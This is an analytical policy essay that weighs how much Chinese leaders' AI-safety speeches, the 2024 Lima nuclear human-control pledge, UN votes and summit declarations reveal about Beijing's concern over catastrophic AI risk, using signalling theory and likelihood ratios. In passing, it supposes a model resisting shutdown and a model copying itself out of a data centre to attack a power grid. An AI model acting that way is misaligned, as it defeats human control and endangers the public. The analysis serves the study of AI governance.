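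The tanks were harder to explain this way. The plan removed 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary, where they would have been most useful for a sudden attack on the West. Arnold Horelick, a Soviet specialist quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed*, said the six divisions and their tanks mattered more to him than the 500,000 men. As in Kydd's theory of reassurance, the withdrawal separated expansionist governments from defensive ones because an expansionist government would have lost more by it.

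Gorbachev also gave up a bargaining chip. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that in the summer of 1988 Soviet officials still saw the cut of 500,000 as part of a mutual reduction. When reporters asked, Gorbachev said he hoped that the United States and the Europeans would "also take certain steps", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev to Cut Troops* (1988), but he did not make the cuts depend on their doing so.

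Foreigners could check whether he kept his word. The House Armed Services Committee of the US Congress monitored the withdrawals and began formally examining them in March 1989. That October, American intelligence analysts observed that the Soviets were not formally obliged to complete the cuts, but that Gorbachev had "a strong interest in demonstrating that he is fulfilling his promises". The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media has published their memorandum. The speech had tied his hands to some extent, and each division that went home added a sunk cost.

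Even this did not convince everyone. Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still have been larger than NATO's after the cuts, and some members of the new Bush administration suspected a scheme to divide the United States from its allies. Governments can take fewer actions of this kind on AI, because an observer can count tanks leaving East Germany more easily than training runs in a data centre.

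### The five questions

The theory and the Soviet case suggest five questions to ask about any Chinese act. This test draws on Fearon, Quek, CSET, and Patell and Guest, but none of them proposed it, and nobody has validated it on a set of past cases. The last column of the table applies the test to the Soviet tank withdrawals, with the threat of an attack in place of catastrophic AI risk.

| Question | What makes the act stronger evidence | Soviet tank withdrawals |
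|---|---|---|
| What does it cost, and who pays? | The state itself gives up something it values | The state lost forces it would need for an attack |
| What is the side benefit? | An unconcerned government would gain little from the act | Some savings, but smaller cuts elsewhere could have saved money too |
| How visible is it? | Outsiders can check that the act happened and continues | Western governments could count units and tanks |
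| How reversible is it? | Undoing it would be slow or expensive | The Soviets could have sent tanks back, but slowly and in plain view |
| How relevant is it to catastrophic risk? | It directly reduces loss of control or mass misuse | It directly reduced the threat of a surprise attack |

To score cost, the official should look at what the leadership loses. The leadership may care little about an expense that falls on companies, but it wants the industry to grow, so a rule that slows the whole industry is a loss for the leadership too. An act is visible if outsiders can verify it, even if the government doesn't advertise it, so an internal order that foreigners discover and confirm counts. To score relevance, the official should note which danger the act addresses.

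An act is strong evidence only if it does well on all five questions, so she should not simply add up the answers. A costly, visible and permanent act is still weak evidence if it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, or if its side benefit alone would justify the cost. An act is moderate evidence if it is relevant and costs the state something, but an unconcerned government might also take it for other reasons or could easily undo it.

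These grades correspond roughly to likelihood ratios below 2 for weak evidence, from 2 to 5 for moderate evidence, and above 5 for strong evidence. If an official starts with an estimate of 30%, one piece of weak evidence leaves it below about 46%, moderate evidence raises it to between 46% and 68%, and strong evidence raises it above 68%. The boundaries are a convention, and careful observers could disagree about whether an act has a ratio of 4 or 6. The Soviet tank withdrawals were strong evidence of defensive aims. The cut of 500,000 troops, taken alone, was moderate evidence at best, because a government with other aims also had good reasons to make it.

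## Whether statements that cost nothing still carry information

Gorbachev's withdrawal was convincing because he gave up tanks. A leader sacrifices nothing by making a speech, so a sceptic would discard all the speeches that make up much of the public evidence about Chinese concern.

### The case for ignoring speeches

The sceptic argues that an official learns nothing from hearing a government say that AI must stay under human control, because concerned and unconcerned governments will both say it. Sounding responsible wins a government some trust abroad and some reassurance at home, whether or not it is concerned. It takes only a paragraph in a speech the leader was going to give anyway, and nobody can catch him lying, because outsiders cannot see what he believes. In the separating condition, c is therefore zero, so b + p ≥ c holds even for an unconcerned government.

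China clearly has something to gain from voicing concern about AI risk. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke in July as a place to pitch China's governance ideas to developing countries. Xiaomeng Lu writes for DigiChina that a country that wants to lead has to engage with others' worries, and notes that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had called for "red lines" on AI the year before. She leaves open whether Beijing's new language is strategic or opportunistic.

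The sceptic's conclusion follows if all the premises hold. Theorists have described conditions under which each of them fails.

### When free talk can inform

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how a speaker who knows something communicates with a listener who must act on it, when messages cost nothing. If the two want the same thing, the speaker tells the truth. If their interests partly align, the speaker can convey rough but not exact information. If their interests are too far apart, the listener ignores the speaker.

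Their best-known example needs little adapting. Suppose China's concern is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Washington will propose limits on AI that bind both countries, and it wants them to match China's concern so that it doesn't give up more than China would. China would like the limits to be stricter by 0.1, because they would also slow the American companies ahead of it. China can't credibly report its exact number, since it would always be tempted to add a little, but it can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. Washington then proposes the middle of the range China reports, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A government whose concern is 0.1 would like limits of 0.2, so it truthfully says "below", because 0.15 is much closer to what it wants than 0.65.

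These statements carry information only while exaggeration might backfire. If China wanted limits stricter by 0.25 or more, it would always say "above", and its words would carry no information. Nor would they if Washington never acted on them. The Daily Jagran (2026) reported that Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A Chinese leader who overstated his concern to Trump therefore ran little risk of receiving a demanding proposal in return.

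The example also shows that a listener can learn less from alarm than from reassurance. "Below" places China's concern between 0 and 0.3, while "above" places it only between 0.3 and 1. As long as China wants more restraint from Washington than Washington would choose, the official should expect China's warnings to be less precise evidence than an admission that it was not very worried.

In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), Anne Sartori argues that a state caught bluffing finds it harder to settle later disputes with words, so states often speak honestly to preserve their reputation. Suppose a successful lie is worth 4 and the reputation is worth 10. Honesty is the better choice if others have an even chance of exposing the lie, because the expected loss is 5, but lying is better if they have one chance in ten, because the expected loss is 1. A leader who claims to take AI risk seriously is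 in the second situation, because the claim is hard to disprove. If he said that no Chinese laboratory would release a certain kind of model before a regulator had tested it, he would be much closer to the first.

A statement that is free to make can still have consequences that hurt the speaker. Robert Trager points out in *Diplomacy* (2017) that a government which makes a serious demand may drive the other side to arm itself or look for allies. A government that cares little about the issue will not take that risk, so the demand is evidence that the government cares. General statements about AI safety provoke almost nobody. But if Xi announced that a Chinese model had resisted an attempt to shut it down, foreign customers might leave, investors might sell, and Washington might cite the announcement as a reason for tighter chip controls. A government that cared only about its image would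 keep the incident secret.

### What moved American beliefs over Berlin

Theory shows that cheap talk can convey information, but not how often it does. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) measured how American leaders reacted to Soviet statements and actions during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin.

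Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 declassified documents. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, and translated broadcasts and press releases recorded what they said in public. Internal White House papers showed how American leaders interpreted these signals. To track Soviet actions, Katagiri and Min searched newspaper reports and found 91 hostile military events, including the building of the Berlin Wall and 81 occasions when convoys or transports were stopped or detained. They coded a sample of the documents by hand for signs that the Soviets were willing to use force, trained a statistical model to code the rest, and compared the results week by week.

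Actions had a larger effect than threats in Katagiri and Min's April 2018 manuscript. One more hostile event eventually raised the number of White House documents expressing worry about Soviet resolve by about 12 to 15% of the weekly average. One more private threat by a senior Soviet official raised it by 5 to 8%. The estimate for a senior official's public threat was 2 to 3%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

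This ranking fits poorly with the theory of tied hands, which predicts that public threats should be more credible than private ones. Katagiri and Min attribute the ranking to noise in public statements. A government speaking in public addresses many audiences at once, and its statements often conflict, while in private it can address one listener. They cite the Middle East war of October 1973, when the United States publicly put its forces on high alert to impress Moscow, but many Soviet leaders concluded that President Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

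The study gives the official reason to weigh actions more heavily than words, with some reservations. It measures what changed American minds, which may differ from what should have changed them. It infers influence from timing, so if a third event prompted both a threat and a worried memorandum, the threat could wrongly appear to have caused the memorandum. It also deals with threats of force, and a government that wants to be feared has different reasons to lie than one that wants to be trusted.

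The result for private statements implies that the Americans who met Xi in Shenzhen may have better evidence than anyone who read the published account, particularly if he told them something he would not say in public.

### Features of an informative Chinese statement

Most people who study Chinese policy have only the public statements, and some of these are better evidence than others.

How much a statement reveals depends partly on its audience. Leaders gain less goodwill abroad from warning their own officials than from warning an international conference, and their subordinates may act on what they hear. During the Berlin crisis, a White House memorandum of November 1961, which Katagiri and Min reproduce, remarked that Khrushchev had dwelt on the horrors of nuclear war in a speech "unusual for delivery to a domestic Soviet audience". Xi was also addressing a domestic audience on 8 July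 2026, when he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong. However, state media publish such speeches, and the leadership knows that foreigners read them.

The speaker's rank matters because people throughout the Chinese system quote Xi in regulatory disputes and major grant applications, as *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan 2026) explains. When he warns of "loss of control", he helps people who want to work on the problem make their case. A leader who wanted only applause abroad, and no interference with the AI industry at home, would have some reason to avoid the phrase. But foreigners also follow Xi more closely than any other Chinese speaker, so he has the most to gain abroad from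 expressing concern.

Specific statements are more informative than vague ones because outsiders can eventually show them to be false. A speaker can be specific about the danger by naming escape from human control or biological weapons instead of *anquan* (safety or security) in general. A speaker can also be specific about the remedy by naming an agency, a threshold or a date. Chinese leaders have lately become more specific about the danger than about the remedy.

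The official also learns more from a statement that conflicts with something else the government wants. Chinese leaders usually avoid such conflicts by praising development and security together. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the pairing to a 2014 declaration by Xi and finds it again in China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, which gives the two equal emphasis. A speaker who endorses both has not said which he would put first if they conflicted. If Xi told developing countries that China would withhold its most dangerous models from them, the admission would hurt his own sales pitch.

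Finally, the official should check whether ministries receive instructions and deadlines after a speech. If they do, even a year later, she should raise her estimate of how informative the speech was. But she has to check that the instructions concern the same danger as the speech. Chinese leaders have called for "emergency response" systems for AI, but Sheehan notes that the first technical document on emergency response for generative models dealt mainly with risks from content, followed by data security, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

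### The Politburo in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, held a study session on AI. According to the summary from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He asked for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Much of the summary was about self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and the use of AI across the economy.

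This statement has several of the features that make talk informative. The top leader was speaking to the people who run the country, and he asked them to do something. It also fitted work already under way. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that a Politburo session on 28 February had placed AI safety under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food and drug safety. Three days earlier, the government had released a new national emergency plan that listed AI among the risks to monitor, next to animal epidemics and financial anomalies. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would be unlikely to start with a domestic emergency plan.

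But the summary did not specify which risks were unprecedented, and better monitoring of AI would also help the censors. Xi also did not suggest that China should accept slower progress in return for safety.

### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

Three months before that session, on 21 January 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He is one of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee and heads the Party commission on science and technology. Concordia AI reports that he called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and said that China would not take part in reckless competition. Concordia AI saw heightened concern in his choice of words, because top officials seldom use the term for specific risks, and when they applied it to finance, concrete government action tended to accompany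 it.

That record is a reason to take the phrase more seriously than ordinary diplomatic language, but most of the other features that would make it informative are missing. Ding was addressing foreign politicians and business leaders, and no one can check a promise to avoid "reckless" competition. China was also behind the United States, so it stood to gain from a slower race regardless of how it viewed the risk. Ding's complaint that AI should not become a "game for the rich" was part of the same argument against American restrictions.

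Ding's best-known comparison was to a driver who cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. It presents safety as a way to develop AI faster. A government that believes this might invest a good deal in safety, but Ding did not say that his government would ever slow AI development.

### Xi in Shanghai

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 was his most detailed public discussion of AI. The first of his four recommendations to other countries was openness, including open-source AI. The second was to "strengthen risk-awareness" and keep AI secure and controllable, which he connected with preventing malicious use and keeping AI under human control. Near the end, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

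Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had used the phrase in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. Because he used it among colleagues first, his staff probably did not invent it for the foreigners at the conference. In his second recommendation, Xi also warned of AI's "inherent and secondary" risks, meaning flaws in the systems themselves and harms from their use or misuse. Lu considers the prominent placement of this warning notable because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or include it in a brief list.

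It is less clear what Xi meant by the phrase. Sheehan finds it a striking way to end the speech but warns that Chinese officials have also used "loss of control" for malfunctioning industrial machinery. Arcesati points to an essay published the day before in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Its idea of human control includes preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI, which is broader than the fear that a very capable system will escape. She doubts that the speech shows concern about the alignment problems that worry AI safety researchers.

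The speech was also much more specific about aid than about risk. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 of them, and anyone can count whether these are delivered. He named no measure against loss of control, no agency to carry one out and no model that China would hold back. In the passage calling for human control, he also criticised countries for "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint aimed at Washington.

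Restricting open-weight models would have been the obvious sacrifice for Beijing to make to show concern. Webster argues that Xi left the tension between openness and control unresolved, and that Beijing evidently did not find the recent releases unacceptably dangerous, since it could have stopped them. Sheehan had expected Xi to endorse open source more strongly if the policy were fixed, and wonders whether Xi quoted an old saying about adapting to change to leave room for a different policy. If so, the speech is slightly better evidence of concern than its wording suggests, but only a later decision could confirm that reading.

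### Xi in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump, according to the published account, that their two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The same day, he presented AI to Asia-Pacific leaders as a source of growth. He called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and recommended the "broad application of AI", in a passage that did not refer to any danger (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports a similar emphasis in his speech to business leaders the day before.

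A sceptic will say that Xi brought up safety only where it might be useful. On this view, he gave up nothing by proposing precautions to a president who did not want them, and other governments could see the contrast. A more generous reader will reply that Xi raised the subject with the one leader whose companies were ahead of China's, as a worried leader would. The published sentence adds very little, because it fits both accounts and Xi had already said much the same in Washington two months earlier.

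### Scoring the four statements

The table applies the five questions. The last column gives a rough likelihood ratio for each statement, estimated by judgment.

| Statement | Cost to the state | Side benefit | Visibility | Reversibility | Relevance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo, April 2025 | Small: officials must act on it | Censorship, economic planning | Only a summary is public | Easy, though Xi's words stay in use | Partial: risks unnamed | 1.5 |
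| Ding, January 2025 | None | A slower race helps the country behind | Speech public, promise too vague to check | Easy | Partial: concerns competition | 1.1 |
| Xi, July 2026 | Small: strengthens those who want stricter rules | Leadership among developing countries | Full text public, measures unnamed | Easy, though Xi's words stay in use | High: names misuse and loss of control | 1.5 |
| Xi to Trump, November 2026 | None | Calmer relations, contrast with Trump | One published account | Easy | High, but general | 1.1 |

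A ratio of 1.5 for the Shanghai speech would be right if, for example, 60% of concerned governments and 40% of unconcerned ones would have warned of loss of control on such an occasion. The ratio would be closer to 1 if almost any government would have used the phrase by mid-2026.

All four statements are weak evidence by the standard set earlier. If they were independent, they would raise an estimate of 30% to about 54%. They are far from independent, because the same leadership approved them all and two repeat the same phrase about human control. Treated as a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2, they raise the estimate to between 39% and 46%. This increase is larger than the sceptic allows but much smaller than a reader might infer from a long list of quotations.

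### Whether insincere statements matter anyway

Some people who accept all this still think the speeches are important because of their effects. They argue that other people in China can use what Xi says about loss of control even if he does not mean it.

There is evidence that such statements do carry information. In an essay published in December 2024, researchers at a think tank close to the security authorities argued that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years". Concordia AI reports that they based this on the leadership's July 2024 decision and recommended measures against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The standards body TC260 published a plan in January 2025 proposing new standards on loss of control and risk assessment. An expert who wants to study how models escape control can now point to a sentence from Xi, which makes the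 work politically safer and easier to fund. Sheehan thinks that language like Xi's in Shanghai could be a "big boost" for such experts.

Censors can also use a leader's call for safe AI. The 2025 standard that Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined requires developers to test their chatbots with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions every month. The accompanying sample questions test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a threat to the state. When a leader doesn't say what he means by "safe," the strongest ministry is likely to decide, and its first concern may be political.

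Foreigners can also quote a statement back to the government that made it. The usual precedent is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted human rights provisions that it did not intend to honour. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that dissidents and Western governments used the text to press the communist states for years. The Soviet authorities imprisoned many of those dissidents. A speech is also easier to disown than a signed document. Chinese citizens could not campaign openly to hold Xi to his words, but scientists and ministries could cite them in internal arguments.

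An American negotiator could easily do the same. Xi has said that governments must keep refining their measures against loss of control, so she could ask which measures China has, which agency runs them and whether they have ever delayed a model. A detailed answer would be better evidence than the speech, because she could check parts of it. If her counterparts repeatedly declined to answer, she should lower her estimate of Chinese concern, but only a little, because both countries are secretive about AI.

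Quotation, grants and new standards could also change the government itself. Officials who spend years preparing for loss of control may come to believe the risk is real, and their budgets and careers will come to depend on that work. A phrase that Xi's speechwriters chose for effect in 2026 could help make the government more concerned by 2030, though it would still be poor evidence of how concerned the government was in 2026.

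## Human control of nuclear launch and other military decisions

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Unlike Xi's speeches, this was a joint commitment with a rival about a particular use of AI.

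### How the two governments came to agree

The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments earlier, in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control and* (2025), quotes the British and French commitment to human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

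China took time to agree. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in Lima, referring to the presidents' meeting in California a year earlier (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). In July 2024 China had suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and in September it had declined to endorse a document on military AI at a summit in Seoul. At the same briefing, a reporter asked Sullivan how Beijing had come to change its position, and he said he could not speak to its decision-making.

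The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner". According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, so neither government could later claim that the other had invented it.

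### What the sentence leaves out

Neither readout defines human control. If a computer recommends a launch and an officer has three minutes to confirm it, the officer formally makes the decision but may have no real chance to disagree. The two governments also did not agree on a way to verify the commitment. Neither has to show the other how its command system works, and it is hard to see how either would discover a breach before a war.

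The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the systems that warn leaders of an attack or suggest how to respond. Errors in those systems can cause a disaster even when people make every decision. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors so, but another officer might have believed it. An AI system that combined data from many sensors could make a similar mistake and give the officer less reason to doubt it.

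The British and French promise is broader on this point, because it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as to executing one. This difference matters more if China is shortening the time its leaders would have to decide. According to Pentagon reports, China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Its leaders would then have to rely on their warning systems.

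### Whether the promise cost China anything

A sceptic would say that China promised to do what it was going to do anyway. A leader who has gathered as much authority as Xi would want to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for himself, even if he had never heard of AI risk. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and he called the statement a basic principle to build on. If the sceptic is right, *c*, the cost of the act, is close to zero, and both types of government would make the promise.

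Autocrats sometimes have reasons to want automation, though this argument assumes they always dislike it. A leader may fear that a surprise attack will kill him before he can respond, or he may distrust the generals who would act in his place. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the order to retaliate if its leaders were dead, though it reportedly kept a few officers in the chain. In 2023 Xi replaced the leaders of China's Rocket Force, which operates its land-based nuclear missiles, so he may have doubts about his own commanders. In Lima he renounced automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, an option that had tempted the Soviet Union, another one-party state, but he could still adopt it in secret.

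The stronger evidence that the promise was a costly signal is that Beijing did not make it when Washington first asked. China may have held back because it dislikes the American approach to nuclear risk. In a 2025 statement to a UN committee, *中国裁军大使沈健在第 80 届联大一委关于核裁军问题的专题发言*, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, condemned the "hypocritical" practice of stirring up confrontation while seeking "guardrails" to manage the resulting crises. He added that measures to reduce nuclear risk could not replace disarmament, and he wanted the United States and Russia, which hold over 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, to make deep cuts first. Xi's promise in Lima was a small measure of the kind his diplomats usually resist, and he made it to the United States, the rival they criticize most often.

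Xi also gave other governments a text to quote. A year later, the UN General Assembly took note of the Chinese and American commitment, quoting it with its date, and urged other states to make similar declarations. A Chinese general who proposed an automatic launch system would have to explain why the proposal did not contradict Xi.

But a government may also hold back a promise that requires no sacrifice, because the promise is worth more once the other side badly wants it. Biden had two months left in office and wanted something to show for four years of managing relations with China. He had little to give in return, and Sullivan admitted that the incoming Trump administration had not assured him it would continue the agreement. China therefore probably expected only a modest reward, mainly a better reputation. The small reward makes the statement slightly better evidence of Chinese concern,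 unless China gave up even less by making it.

A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 seems fair. That would be the ratio if, say, 60% of concerned governments and 50% of unconcerned ones would have agreed to the sentence by late 2024. An official who initially thought it 30% likely that the Chinese government was concerned would then move to about 34%.

The ratio might be 1.5 if she were asking whether China would give something up to prevent an accidental nuclear war, which is a different question from whether it would do so to keep control of frontier models. The Lima sentence limits how much authority a government may give a machine. It doesn't limit the machine's capabilities or specify how developers must test it or what happens if it deceives them. A simple 1980s program that launched missiles by itself would breach the Lima commitment, but a model that copied itself out of a data centre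 and attacked a power grid would not. Governments also had good reason to fear accidental nuclear war long before anyone trained a large model. In May 2026 the news agency AFP observed that little further cooperation on AI had followed the 2024 agreement, in a report that TAG24 published as *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

### China's abstention at the United Nations

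The General Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025 gave China a chance to go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that it was the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. Mexico had proposed the resolution, and its delegate stressed that the text created no new process and cost no money, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

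The resolution covers several matters missing from the Lima sentence. It demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, which carries information to leaders as well as orders from them. It warns that AI systems can "hallucinate", or produce convincing falsehoods, and that their errors could lead to accidental nuclear use. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies and doctrines that put human control into practice, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they do so.

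The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that all the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained.

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists an explanation of vote by China in the committee that debated the draft. The Chinese delegate's remarks the day before, on another nuclear resolution sponsored by Japan, suggest one likely objection. He rejected attempts to make nuclear transparency a uniform standard and argued that each country should act voluntarily, according to its own forces and security. China has far fewer warheads than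 the United States or Russia, and secrecy helps to protect them. A government with that view would be uneasy about a call to publish its command doctrine, even a voluntary one.

Another possible explanation is that China had doubts about the drafting, as Japan and Switzerland did. Japan has no nuclear weapons to hide, but it also abstained. Its delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that Japan wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

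China's abstention was not a retreat from the position it took in Lima. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quoted their own promise with approval, so a country could clearly oppose the text without opposing human control. Still, voting in favour would not have bound China to anything, and it could have won credit with more than a hundred governments while the United States voted no. China evidently cared more about avoiding pressure to disclose its nuclear doctrine than about that credit and any safety benefit it expected from the resolution.

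China's behaviour on a second resolution that day fits this reading. The Assembly adopted a general text on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed. According to the United Nations press service, China neither opposed it nor was among the five that abstained. China seems comfortable with broad principles about military AI but less so with texts that concern its own nuclear command. This is slight evidence against concern, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 0.9, which would lower an estimate of 30% to about 28%.

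### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The understanding of 19 November 2026 covers far more than nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence that China agreed to it. The day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on the need for human involvement in military decisions. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Bessent counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

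Bessent described the agreement in significantly different ways during the interview. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A drone that loses its radio link to enemy jamming can either turn back or choose a target by itself. If people must take part in every military decision, it has to turn back, and a country that expects to fight under heavy jamming would lose a good deal of military capability under that rule. If a person must only be involved in launching a major operation, the drone may attack, because a general ordered the operation. Almost every military operation in history has met that standard. Bessent's broad version would therefore restrict the Chinese armed forces far more than his narrow one, which would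 hardly restrict them at all.

Both governments' other conduct points towards the narrow version. In September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Earlier that year, both countries declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports. China has also defined the autonomous weapons it objects to very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it listed features such as acting without human involvement throughout a task, being impossible to switch off, and learning to do things that people did not expect. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so China would give up little by ruling it out. But the last two features resemble what researchers fear from loss of control, so the definition shows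 that Chinese diplomats have thought about the danger.

### A promise that only one side reports

Xinhua's account is much vaguer. In the sentence Rediff quotes from it, Xi proposes that both countries keep AI under human control. The sentence does not mention military decisions or any agreement between the two countries.

Beijing can confirm an American account when it wants to. After the presidents' meeting in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would begin talks on AI. The following Tuesday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. In Lima, both governments had published the commitment on nuclear weapons. A similar Chinese statement about military operations would have publicly confirmed the Shenzhen understanding in the same way.

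Without one, the official has to judge Bessent as well as Xi. Bessent had reason to present the trip as a success, and he may have turned a general remark about human control into an agreement about war. Or Xi may have agreed in the room but preferred not to be bound in public. Each side may also have honestly understood "human control" differently, since the phrase is loose and the leaders were speaking through interpreters.

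The uncertainty weakens the signal in two ways. First, a promise ties a government's hands only if others know about it. If China later fielded weapons that chose their own targets, it could say it had never agreed not to, and the Americans would have only Bessent's word as evidence that it had. Second, the official may be drawing conclusions from a Chinese act that never happened. Suppose that 60% of concerned governments and 50% of unconcerned ones would have agreed in Shenzhen, the same figures as for Lima, and that Bessent would report an agreement 90% of the time if Xi had made one and 30% of the time if Xi had made only a general remark. Out of 100 concerned governments, 54 would agree and be reported as agreeing, and 12 would be reported as agreeing when they had not, for a total of 66. The total for 100 unconcerned governments is 60. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1.

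As with the private Soviet threats over Berlin, Xi's private promise might still deserve more weight than a published one, at least from the Americans who heard it. China also received no visible concession on technology in return. In the same interview, Bessent defended the latest chip restrictions, called Chinese models "dangerous" and insisted that the United States must stay ahead. Xi did, however, have other reasons to want a friendly meeting.

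| Act | Cost to the state | Side benefit | Visibility | Reversibility | Relevance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Very small: gives up automatic launch, which China probably did not want | Reputation as a responsible nuclear power | Both governments published it, but nobody can check compliance | Easy in secret, embarrassing in public | Partial: mainly nuclear accidents | 1.2 |
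| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Almost none if it covers only the launch of major operations | Calmer relations with Washington | Only the American side has described a military agreement | Easy: China can deny having agreed | Partial: autonomy in war | 1.1 |

Later American remarks did not settle the matter. Trump told reporters on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", a word China's disarmament ambassador had mocked a year earlier. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, reports that Trump also spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The White House had not answered a request for details of the agreement when the article appeared.

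Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text issued there would settle whether China had agreed. It would raise the ratio much further only if it also covered decisions that armed forces want to automate, such as choosing targets once an operation has begun.

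## Summit declarations that China signed and refused

Long before the Miami meeting, China had accepted four statements on AI at international summits and stayed out of several others. The official learns little from a signature on a text that imposes no obligations. She can learn more from a refusal, which may show which clause China found too burdensome, but may show only that Beijing disliked the host. She can sometimes tell the difference by comparing texts that are alike in most respects.

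### The civilian summits

Britain held the first of these summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. Of the summit texts China has accepted, this one comes closest to naming catastrophic AI risk. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about biotechnology and cybersecurity, and they mentioned problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". But they promised only to identify shared risks, build "respective" policies at home and collaborate "as appropriate", so China could comply without changing anything.

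The next summit was held in Seoul six months later. On the first day, ten countries and the EU agreed to support AI safety institutes and share research, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI*. Almost all of them were American allies, and India and Brazil were missing too, so China's absence means little.

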